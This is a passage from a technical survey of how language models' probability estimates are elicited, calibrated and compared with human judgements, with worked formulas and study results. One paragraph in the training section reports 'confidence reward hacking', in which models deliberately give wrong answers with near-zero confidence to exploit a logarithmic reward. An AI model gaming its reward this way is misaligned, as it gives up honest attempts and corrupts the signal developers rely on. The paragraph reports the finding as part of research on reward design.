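| Token probabilities | Read the probability of each answer option and rescale so that they add up to 1 | One call, if the provider reveals token probabilities | The answer format changes the result |
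| Sentence probability | Multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a description of the event | One pass through the model per sentence | Rare words and long sentences get low values |
| Repeated sampling | Ask the same question many times and count the answers | Often 30 to 50 full replies | A moderate probability can turn into the same answer every time |
| Stated number | Ask for a number from 0 to 100 | One short reply | Overconfidence and habitual round numbers |
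| Several estimates | Ask for several numbers and average them | One longer reply, or several replies | Errors that the estimates share do not cancel |

### Token probabilities over the answer options

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether a new café will still be open in a year. The next token is "Yes" with probability 0.42 and "No" with probability 0.28, and the other 0.30 goes to openings such as "It" and "Probably". The usual step is to divide each option's probability by the total for all the options, so "Yes" gets 0.42/0.70, or 60%. For a set of options $J$,

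$$b(j) = \frac{P(j)}{\sum_{k \in J} P(k)}$$

The two options' total probability is also worth reporting, because if it were only 0.05, the 60% would describe replies the model almost never gives.

Chat models often start with a phrase such as "I would choose", so the first token may not show the answer. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2026) instead take the probabilities at the first token that settles the choice and rescale them. They call the result "model belief", but take no position on whether models have beliefs. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose between buying Pampers nappies, Huggies nappies or neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents each, while the price of Pampers varied from 25 to 40 cents, and the model answered 1,000 times at each of 16 prices. On average, the sixth token settled the choice.

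They prove that, at temperature 1, these probabilities average out to the share of replies that choose each brand. Once the model has written an opening, $b(j)$ is the chance that it goes on to choose brand $j$. Averaging over all the openings it might write therefore gives the overall chance of choosing $j$:

$$\mathbb{E}[b(j)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(\text{choice} = j \mid \text{opening})\big] = \Pr(\text{choice} = j)$$

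Reading probabilities takes fewer replies than counting choices, because each reply yields a fraction instead of a single choice. Sun and Zhang needed 5 replies per price using probabilities, and 93 using choices, to estimate the effect of price to within 10%. With the newer GPT-5.2, using probabilities took about a sixth as many replies as using choices.

A simpler approach is to require a one-word answer, so that the first token always determines the choice. When Sun and Zhang tried this, the share choosing Pampers changed more abruptly with price. They advise against using this format only because it is convenient.

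Token probabilities are also hard to interpret when a model reasons before it answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested them on a model trained to reason about questions that draw on several documents. The probability of the final answer separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method tested, with an AUROC of 0.72. But its expected calibration error was 0.36, because the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning and then gives it a probability near 1 when writing it out.

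### The probability of a whole sentence

A researcher can also skip the question and compute the probability of a sentence that describes the event:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

This works even for a model that has only been pretrained and cannot follow instructions. The trouble is that the result depends on much more than the likelihood of the event. We can split it into three factors:

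$$P(\text{sentence}) = P(\text{subject}) \times P(\text{event} \mid \text{subject}) \times P(\text{wording} \mid \text{event})$$

The probability a language model assigns to a sentence describing an event is the product of the chance that a text raises the subject, the chance that it then describes the event as happening, and the chance that it uses those exact words. Only the second factor resembles the probability of the event, and even that reflects what people write about. For example, people rarely write that they breathed this morning, although nearly all of them did.

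A sentence's probability also depends on its length. A ten-token sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 0.3 has a probability of about 0.000006, and one more such token cuts that by 70%, even if it adds nothing to the meaning. Averaging the log probability over the tokens reduces the effect of length, but an unusual word still lowers the score. Comparing sentences with the same opening helps more, because they share a subject, but the choice of words in the ending still affects the score, as with "an airfryer" and "an oven".

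Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, adds up the probabilities of phrases that share a meaning, because rewording a prompt can shift probability from one phrase to another. For example, one prompt might give "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and a reworded prompt with the same information might give 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but the total for "urgent" is 0.60 both times. Dixon groups the phrases using a list drawn up in advance and then calibrates the totals on separate cases, which might turn the 0.60 into 0.51.

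Adding up the probabilities of synonyms does not help when the prompt's wording leads the model to the wrong answer. In an example from *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), the prompt contained two literal cues for one state, and the model gave that state almost all of the phrase probability. A reference calculation that combined all five pieces of evidence favoured a different state. Calibration on separate cases recovered much of the probability missing from that second state.

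### Repeated sampling

Repeated sampling needs no access to the model's internal numbers. The researcher asks the same question $n$ times in fresh conversations and records the share of each answer. With 50 replies, a share near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, as it would with 50 human votes. Researchers must also group open-ended answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues used a second language model to group their 50 replies per question.

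The share measures how consistently the model gives an answer, which may differ from how likely it would rate the event. A model could put the café's chance of surviving at 60% and still answer "yes" every time. To get an estimate comparable with people's likelihood ratings, the researcher can repeatedly ask the model for a number and average the responses.

Sampling can also understate confidence, as Nakkiran and colleagues found when pretrained models reasoned step by step about school mathematics problems. The most common answer was almost always right, but it made up only a modest share of the 50 replies because attempts went wrong in different ways.

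The temperature should be 1. At lower settings, Sun and Zhang found that sampling exaggerated the share of the more popular brand.

### A stated number

Asking the model for a number takes only one short reply and matches the question that people answer in a rating study. But the stated number can differ sharply from the model's behaviour. In Sun and Zhang's first experiment, the model chose Pampers nappies almost every time when they were cheaper than Huggies, and about half the time at 34 cents. In a second experiment, Sun and Zhang kept the descriptions and prices but asked for the probability of choosing each option. The stated probability of choosing Pampers stayed between about 42% and 49% at every price.

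Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may be unable to report its own choice probabilities, much as shoppers struggle to say how strong their preferences are. The instruction in the new prompt not to pick just one brand may also have made the model's percentages less extreme, and the model may have answered with roughly each brand's usual market share. Whatever the reason, the stated percentages poorly predicted how often the model chose each brand.

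Dixon warns that a stated number may also reflect rounding or how the model tends to follow instructions. In Dixon's tests on financial text with two models, probabilities derived from phrases outperformed the numbers the same models stated.

Presenting an answer as the model's own can also inflate its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six models an exam question with one of its possible answers and asked how confident they were that the answer was right. The answer appeared either in the user's message or as the model's own earlier reply. Average confidence was higher for the "own" reply on all three measures, by 16 percentage points for the token probability of "True", 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for verbal labels from "very low" to "very high". Putting the answer in the user's message reduced overconfidence without retraining.

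This affects comparisons of people's and models' confidence in their own answers more than comparisons of event ratings, because the researcher normally describes the event in the user's message. Verbal labels add another problem, since researchers have to convert them into numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues spaced their seven labels evenly, which made "somewhat high" 67%, but people and models may not use the words that way.

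### Several estimates combined

Averaging two guesses from the same person can be more accurate than using one, so it is natural to ask a model for several. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked for five estimates $p_m$ with weights $w_m$ and combined them:

$$\bar p = \frac{\sum_m w_m p_m}{\sum_m w_m}$$

One item describes Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking and recording birds, and asks for the probability that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is 1.925%. When Jhang asked for a single estimate, the model gave 2%.

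Across several tasks, the extra estimates did not reliably remove bias. Jhang preregistered 45 tests on five recent model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some tests compared the two formats, and others looked for a bias in single estimates. Eleven confirmed an effect in a particular direction, but only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set for an effect to matter, and it was harmful. It came from a task in which the model was told that an event had happened and then asked how likely the event was. Giving five estimates instead of one moved the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b about 10 points further below 100%, but moved Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 4 points closer to it.

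Jhang then measured the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them in the calculation. On problems with a calculable answer, asking for weights as well as estimates raised the average error by 2.75 points in one task and 2.05 in another. It also widened the gap between positively and negatively worded versions of the same problem by 3.88 points. For the same set of replies, using the weights rather than ignoring them changed these figures by less than 0.07 points. Almost all of the harm therefore came from asking for weights, which changed the estimates themselves.

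Averaging only helps with errors that differ between estimates. If $m$ estimates each have variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\big(1 + (m-1)\rho\big)$$

Averaging five estimates with independent errors cuts the typical random error by 55%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for five numbers in one reply, averaging cuts it by only 8%. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the estimates share. Separate calls with differently worded questions should give less correlated errors, and we can use the calibration set to test whether their average is more accurate than a single estimate.

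### Before and after chat tuning

The best method also depends on how developers trained the model. Tuning a pretrained model into a chat assistant tends to damage its calibration. To separate the effect of tuning from that of the chat template (the markers that divide a conversation into turns), Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran each tuned model with and without the template. Tuning alone raised the average calibration error by 0.131, and the template added another 0.027.

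Tuning also increased the error when the models were asked explicitly for their confidence. When they assessed each of the four possible answers in turn, the average error across the six models rose from 0.10 before tuning to 0.29 after it for the probability of "True", and from 0.39 to 0.61 for stated percentages. These errors are large partly because three of the four answers are wrong, so a model that expresses confidence in every answer does very badly. In 2023, Tian and colleagues had reported that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in tuned models. The newer results are a reason to check this for each model.

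Tuning can also make answers more sensitive to phrasing. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rewording a question changed the answers of Meta's Llama 2 more after tuning on human feedback than before. It is therefore worth asking a chat model each question in several ways.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense blame part of the problem on benchmarks that score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy. They also note that training on human feedback can make a model adjust its confidence to suit the user's opinion. A prompt for a comparison study should therefore not hint at what the researcher expects.

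### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Most corrections adjust the model's output without changing the model itself. The simplest is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017. It divides all the scores by one number, $T$, before the softmax. Suppose a model gives three labels scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −0.5. The softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06. With $T = 2$, the scores become 1.0, 0.25 and −0.25, and the probabilities become 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16. The order of the labels stays the same, so the model's accuracy does not change.

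To fit $T$, the researcher looks for the value that gives the correct labels $y_i$ in the calibration set the highest probability:

$$T^* = \arg\min_T \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_T(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Only one number has to be learned, so a few hundred cases should usually be enough. A researcher who has probabilities but no raw scores can use the logarithms of the probabilities, which differ from the scores by a constant that cancels in the softmax.

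For a yes-or-no event, temperature scaling can only move every estimate towards 50% or away from it. It cannot fix a model that rates everything too high. Platt scaling can, because it fits a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a s + b)}}, \qquad s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.4$, an estimate of 90% becomes 67% and an estimate of 50% becomes 40%. Stated estimates of exactly 0% or 100% need care because they make $s$ infinite. In one analysis that needed the same transformation, Jhang moved such values to 0.5% and 99.5%.

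Isotonic regression drops the formula. It finds the function $g$ that comes closest to the outcomes without ever decreasing:

$$\min_g \sum_i \big(g(p_i) - y_i\big)^2 \quad \text{with } g(p_i) \le g(p_j) \text{ whenever } p_i \le p_j$$

Suppose a model assigns five events probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%, and the second, fourth and fifth happen, so the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third outcomes are out of order, so the method averages them, and the corrected probabilities are 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%. The method can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the probabilities, but here it assigns 100% on the basis of only two events. It needs far more data than the other two methods, often a thousand cases or more.

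With several labels, corrections use anywhere from one fitted number to many. In this table, $z$ is the list of scores and $K$ is the number of labels.

| Correction | Formula | Fitted numbers | With 3 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | softmax$(z/T)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | softmax$(z_k/T_k)$ | $K$ | 3 |
| Platt scaling, one slope and intercept per label | softmax$(a_k z_k + b_k)$ | $2K$ | 6 |
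| Dirichlet calibration | softmax$(Wz + b)$ | $K^2 + K$ | 12 |
| Isotonic regression | Non-decreasing steps | One per step | Depends on the data |

### The target determines the correction

The same formulas can calibrate a model to outcomes, to majority labels or to the whole distribution of human answers. To use the whole distribution, the researcher replaces the single correct label with the share $\pi_{ik}$ of people who gave label $k$ to case $i$:

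$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} \pi_{ik} \log p_T(k \mid x_i)$$

The loss for each case is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the human shares. The same formula works with an average likelihood rating. If people put the café's chance at 66% on average, "yes" gets 0.66 and "no" gets 0.34.

The three targets can call for very different corrections. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer 80% on every one of a set of yes-or-no questions. Its preferred answer always matches the majority's, 60% of people choose it each time, and it turns out to be right 70% of the time. To turn 80% into a target share $q$, the temperature must be

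$$T = \frac{\log(0.8/0.2)}{\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)}$$

| Target | Share to match | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 100% | As close to 0 as possible |
| Outcomes | 70% | 1.6 |
| Human answers | 60% | 3.4 |

The first correction makes the model more confident, and the other two make it less confident. If the preferred answer had been right only 30% of the time, no temperature could have made the model's probabilities match the outcomes, because dividing the scores by a temperature never moves an answer's probability across 50%.

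Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that fitting the temperature to majority labels makes a model overconfident whenever people disagree and the model is fairly accurate. On a disputed case, the majority label is always counted as correct, so the loss falls as the model becomes more confident, and the fitted temperature ends up too low. They demonstrate this on artificial data in which people split 70/30 on one group of cases. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 3.3% to 1.1% when measured against majority labels, but raised it from 6.3% to 9.6% when measured against labels drawn at random from the human distribution.

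They then tested two language classifiers on the disputed sentence pairs in ChaosNLI, using half of the pairs for calibration. The table gives the expected calibration error against randomly drawn human labels.

| Correction | RoBERTa-Large | DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 36.0% |
| Temperature fitted to majority labels | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Dirichlet calibration fitted to majority labels | 11.6% | 12.7% |
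| Temperature fitted to human shares | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| Temperature fitted to one human label per case | 2.8% | 3.2% |

Fitting the correction to majority labels helped because both classifiers started out extremely overconfident, but the corrected probabilities still showed much less uncertainty than people did. A more flexible correction fitted to the same labels did slightly worse, which suggests that the main problem was using majority labels as the target.

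In the last row, one randomly chosen label per case did as well as the full set of 100, so calibration is possible on a small budget. A single vote is a very noisy estimate of one case's share, but the temperature is one number fitted to about 1,500 cases, so the noise averages out. Checking afterwards whether the model matches people on each case still takes many raters per case.

Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, found the same pattern with other classifiers. On ChaosNLI, the temperature that best matched the human shares was 2.2 to 3.5 times as high as the one fitted to single labels. For images of everyday objects, where people disagree much less, it was about 1.3 times as high. Isotonic regression left a similar gap. Both studies used classifiers much smaller than today's chat models, so the exact temperatures will not apply to those models, but the argument about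 the target does not depend on model size.

### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

Developers can also build calibration into training. In the usual reinforcement learning for reasoning, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that such a reward should be expected to produce overconfidence.

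Damani and colleagues instead had a model write an answer and a confidence $q$ after its reasoning, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one,

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

A model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.49 if it states 70% and 0.45 if it states 90%. When it states its true chance of being right, $p$, its expected score is $p^2$, so it also scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

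Other penalties can make deliberately wrong answers more rewarding than honest attempts. Suppose the reward uses the logarithmic score instead, so that a correct answer earns $1 + \log q$ and a wrong one earns $\log(1-q)$. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence close to zero earns almost 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and found that models do it selectively on real datasets. The Brier version avoids this problem only if the penalty carries no more weight than the reward for being correct.

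Rewards that prevent this trick can still bias a model's estimates. One that Tan and colleagues tested gives $q$ for a correct answer and $q + \log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% lowers its expected reward by 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.05. With the Brier reward, the loss is 0.04 in both cases. In their experiments, models trained on asymmetric rewards of this kind tended to shift their estimates in the direction that loses less reward. A model's habit of giving low or high numbers may therefore come from its training reward and have little to do with the cases.

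Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions, removing some of the supporting documents so that many of the questions could not be answered with confidence. Ordinary training left a calibration error of 0.37, and the new reward reduced it to 0.03 with almost the same accuracy (62% against 63%). On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.46 with ordinary training and 0.21 with the new reward, which is better but still far from calibrated. A follow-up, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning.

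All these rewards depend on whether the model's answer is correct, so they could move a model away from human judgements wherever people are wrong. A developer could replace the correct answers with human ratings, but the training would then be a correction with billions of parameters, and agreement with people would mainly show that the training had worked.

### When the correction creates the agreement

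Much smaller corrections can also create agreement. In a hypothetical set of 200 events, the average human ratings centre on 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A model's raw estimates have a root-mean-square error of 25 points against these averages, which a fitted correction reduces to 9. Platt scaling would also reduce the error of a rule that gives every event 50%, from 22 points to 10, because the fitted intercept turns every 50% into 70%.

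| | Raw error | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 25 points | 9 points |
| 50% for every event | 22 points | 10 points |

Most of the model's improvement came from learning where human ratings are centred, and a rule that ignores the events gets the same benefit. The remaining point of improvement is small but real, and with a straight-line correction it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between the model's estimates and the human averages.

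The sentences about staying awake gave a similar result. The regression that Lepori and colleagues fitted to sentence probabilities came close to the human share for 5 days, but it gave nearly the same figure for hours and years, so the model's probabilities contributed little to the near match.

Dogah warns that weak classifiers can also appear to match human judgements. On one half of ChaosNLI, three models chose the majority label only 50 to 53% of the time, which Dogah describes as near chance for three labels. After temperature scaling fitted to the shares of people choosing each label, the models' Brier scores against those shares were between 0.16 and 0.17 (lower is better). A classifier with 75% accuracy on the other half scored 0.14. Where people are divided, a model that spreads its probability widely will come close to the human shares even if it cannot tell one case from another.

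The simplest control that helps separate the model's contribution from the correction's is to report raw and corrected results together. Readers also need to know how many parameters the correction has and how many cases it was fitted on, since a Dirichlet correction with 12 fitted parameters can match patterns in the human judgements much more closely than a single temperature can.

The same correction should then be applied to some deliberately weak baselines. One gives every event the same probability, and another uses only the length of the sentence. A third shuffles the model's outputs among the cases before the correction is fitted, which keeps their overall spread but breaks their connection with the events. The model should be credited only with its improvement over these baselines on the test set.

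Another check is to compare how the model's estimates and people's average estimates rank the events. For yes-or-no events, temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope leave the model's ranking unchanged. If the corrected estimates are close to people's averages but rank the events quite differently, the closeness is probably due mostly to the correction.

A test on another subject is harder to pass. If people's ratings there centre on 45%, the rule that now gives every event 70% is off by 27 points. Real corrections can also do worse on new material. Damani and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict whether a model's answers were correct, and its calibration error rose from 0.07 on familiar material to 0.24 on new sets of questions. If a model's error grows on a new subject but it still ranks the events much as people do, its information still applies there and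 only the correction needs refitting.

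## Measuring how closely model and humans agree

A model can rank events exactly as people do and still give probabilities far from theirs. Each measure of agreement covers only some aspect of how well the model agrees with people, so a researcher needs to decide which aspect to study before choosing a measure.

| Question | Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Do the model's estimates rise in a straight line with people's? | Pearson correlation | Estimates that are all too high, or all too close to 50% |
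| Does the model put the cases in the same order? | Spearman correlation | The size of the differences |
| How far apart are the two numbers on a typical case? | Mean absolute gap | Whether the model can tell the cases apart |
| How much probability would have to move to match people's shares? | Total variation distance | Whether the error lies in similar or very different answers |
| How much does one answer reveal about whether it came from people or the model? | Jensen–Shannon divergence | The same |
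| Is the model less certain about the cases that divide people? | Correlation between human and model entropy | Which answers the model prefers, and overconfidence on every case |

### One number per case

The first three measures suit likelihood ratings. If $h_i$ is the average human estimate for case $i$ and $m_i$ is the model's, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

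The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the estimates. The mean absolute gap is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lvert m_i - h_i \rvert$$

Suppose people's average estimates for five events are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table compares four hypothetical models with them.

| Model's estimates | Pearson | Spearman | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 |
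| 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.99 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 every time | Undefined | Undefined | 0.24 |

The model in the second row has a perfect rank correlation but the largest gap, even larger than that of a model that always answers 0.5. The ranking of real models can also depend on the measure. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with people who had rated the emotional tone of sentences from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest correlation with people on how pleasant a sentence was (0.67), and Qwen3-8B had the lowest (0.49). But Qwen3-8B had the smallest average gap across all the ratings, at 0.41 points compared with 0.51 for GPT-5.4-mini.

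The estimates of the model in the first row of the table seem to follow people's but are slightly less extreme. Whether that is a fault depends on how often the events happen. Suppose each event stands for 100 similar ones, and they occur at the model's rates, so that 30 of the first hundred happen, 40 of the second, and so on. The model is then perfectly calibrated, and people are too extreme, since they gave 10% to events that happen 30% of the time. The model's Brier score is 0.23. People's is 0.25, which is what they would have scored by answering 50% every time. If a developer moved every model estimate halfway towards people's, the mean gap would shrink from 0.12 to 0.06, but the model's Brier score would worsen to 0.235.

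If the events instead occur at the rates people estimated, people score 0.17 and the model 0.19, and moving the model's estimates towards people's would improve its score. The correlation and the gap are the same in both situations because neither formula uses outcomes.

### Shares of answers

When people choose between labels, each case has a whole distribution to match. Suppose 60% of people choose the first of three labels, 30% the second and 10% the third, while a model gives them 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Both have the same favourite and the same order. The total variation distance between the human shares $p$ and the model's probabilities $q$ is

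$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \lvert p_k - q_k \rvert$$

Here the distance is half of 0.30 + 0.22 + 0.08, or 0.30, so 30 percentage points of the model's probability are on the wrong label. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no label in common.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, $a = (p+q)/2$:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log_2\frac{p_k}{a_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log_2\frac{q_k}{a_k}$$

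The Jensen–Shannon divergence also runs from 0 to 1, and it stays finite when a model gives zero probability to a label that some people chose. In the example it is 0.09. Some studies report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.30 here, so readers need to know which of the two is being reported.

The correlation across labels within each case is a poor substitute for these distances. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) points out that the correlation between log probabilities is exactly 1 whenever the model's distribution is a sharpened version of people's. For example, if we square human shares of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and rescale them to sum to 1, we get 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The log probabilities of the two distributions correlate perfectly, but the total variation distance between them is 0.18.

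Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The human shares in the example have an entropy of 1.30 bits and the model's probabilities 0.54 bits, so the model's probabilities are much more concentrated than people's answers. Correlating the two entropies across all cases shows whether the model's uncertainty rises where people disagree. The correlation can be high even when the entropies differ in size. If people's entropies on three cases are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 bits and the model's are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the correlation is 1, although the model is far too certain every time. For this reason, *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) recommends reporting a distance as well. Baan and colleagues subtract the human entropy from the model's, which gives −0.75 bits in the three-label example and shows whether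 the model is too certain or too uncertain.

Estimating the entropy of human judgements requires many raters. Inoshita and colleagues tested four models on emotion labels and found that the models' entropy correlated with human entropy at only 0.20 to 0.24, but the human distributions came from three to five annotators per text. Noise in those distributions lowers any correlation, but it does not explain the whole shortfall, because a small classifier trained on the same kind of labels reached 0.47.

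### The noise ceiling

Because human averages contain sampling error, even a model that knew the true average opinion on every case would not reach a correlation of 1. The usual way to estimate the highest correlation it could reach, the noise ceiling, has four steps:

1. Divide each case's raters at random into two equal halves and average the ratings in each half.
2. Correlate the two sets of averages across cases to get $r_{\text{half}}$.
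3. Convert this into the reliability of the full average, $\rho = 2r_{\text{half}}/(1+r_{\text{half}})$, because averages over all the raters are less noisy than averages over half of them.
4. Take the square root of $\rho$.

If the halves correlate at 0.72, the reliability is 1.44/1.72, or 0.84, and the ceiling is about 0.91. The square root is there because the noise affects only one side of the comparison. Write each human average as a true value $s$ plus noise $e$. Two independent sets of averages both contain noise, and their correlation is the reliability. A perfect model gives $s$ itself, and its correlation with one noisy set is higher:

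$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(s)}{\text{Var}(s)+\text{Var}(e)}, \qquad \text{Corr}(s,\, s+e) = \sqrt{\rho}$$

Split-half reliability is the largest share of variance that a model could explain, so it is the ceiling for $r^2$, and its square root is the ceiling for $r$. Forgetting the square root makes models look better than they are. If reliability is 0.84, a model with a correlation of 0.80 seems to reach 95% of what is possible, but it reaches only 87% of the correct ceiling, 0.91. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* reports that this mistake is the most common reading of split-half reliability in the literature it reviewed.

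The ceiling of 0.91 applies to a model that gives the same answer each time. If the model's estimates vary between runs, the ceiling is roughly the square root of the product of the human and model reliabilities, the formula that *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses. With a model reliability of 0.90, the ceiling drops from 0.91 to 0.87. Averaging more of the model's replies raises it again, as does adding human raters. If 20 raters per case gave the original ceiling of 0.91, 50 would give about 0.96.

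It helps to repeat the random split many times and average the results. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) warns that the estimate can still be unreliable when the halves barely correlate, and is more reliable with many cases and many ratings of each. When each case has a different random set of raters, the intraclass correlation can be used to estimate the same quantity. It compares the variation between cases with the variation between raters of the same case. *SCRIBE* (2026) computed ceilings both ways for one set of human ratings, and they differed by at most 0.005.

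The ceiling is often much higher than the correlation a single person achieves. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 people rated the fluency of language learners. The average of their ratings is so reliable that the ceiling is 0.99, but a single rater's scores correlate with that average at only about 0.6. A model with a correlation of 0.75 would easily beat a typical rater but still fall well short of the ceiling, so "human-level" agreement means little unless the researcher says whether it refers to a single rater or the ceiling.

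Estimated ceilings can also be too low. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) found that each of the estimators neuroscientists use underestimates the true ceiling in some settings. One common estimator does so when the people whose responses are averaged consistently differ from one another, because it counts those differences as noise. Raters with firm but opposed views would create the same problem, so a model can score slightly above an estimated ceiling without having seen the answers.

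A high ceiling also does not show that the raters were the right people to ask. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model score 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had already rated. Depending on the quality being rated, the model's scores correlated with the experts' averages at 0.43 to 0.61 and with the crowdworkers' at 0.03 to 0.07. The crowdworkers' averages were highly reliable, with ceilings of about 0.91, but the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the model's scores did. This suggests that the two groups were judging different things, which a correction for noise would not have revealed.

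### Human groups and models on German parliamentary debates

Distances between distributions have no equally simple ceiling formula, but a researcher can instead measure how far apart two groups of people are on the same cases. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) does this for extracts from speeches. Trained student assistants decided whether each extract expressed solidarity with migrants, opposition to it, both or neither, then chose among ten finer labels. The researchers compared the shares of these labels with the votes of an ensemble of three open-weight models. They also compared random groups of annotators with each other, and shuffled the models' answers among the extracts to get a random baseline.

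| Total variation distance | Ten fine labels | Four broad labels |
|---|---|---|
| Between human groups | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Ensemble and humans | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Single models and humans | 0.57 to 0.59 | 0.33 to 0.42 |
| Shuffled model answers and humans | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The ensemble covers 87% of the distance from the shuffled baseline to the human one on the fine labels, but only 68% on the broad labels. The fine-label result looks better partly because the human groups were so far apart. Only four or five assistants worked on each batch of extracts, so each group had just a few votes, and groups that small would differ by chance even if they had identical views. If two pairs of people come from a population that splits 60/40 between two labels, the expected distance between the pairs is 0.36. For two groups of 50, it would be about 0.08.

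A model could therefore match the human figure of 0.45 and still be far from the true distribution. The single models are also at a disadvantage against the ensemble, because each gave all its probability to one label. When people split 60/40 on an extract, such an answer is at least 0.40 away from that split, however good the model is.

ChaosNLI has 100 votes on each item, which gave Baan and colleagues enough for a stricter test. They drew 20 of the votes on each item and measured how far these were from the full set, as a realistic target for a very good classifier. A real classifier's distances from the full set ranged much higher.

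### Easy cases and disputed cases

Many obvious cases can produce a high correlation on their own. Suppose half the events in a test are impossible, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, and both people and the model rate them near 5%. The other half are possible, and both rate them 60% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Within each half, the model's ratings are unrelated to people's. The overall Pearson correlation is still about 0.94, and the Spearman correlation about 0.75, because both people and the model rate the possible events higher than the impossible ones. If the study is about judging likelihood, the informative figure is the correlation among the possible events, which is zero.

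Disputed cases can mislead in the opposite direction, making people look unreliable and the model good in comparison. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared Claude 3 Sonnet's labels with human labels on sentence pairs from MNLI. The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Sentence pairs | Between people | Model and human majority |
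|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fewer than four of five agreed (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

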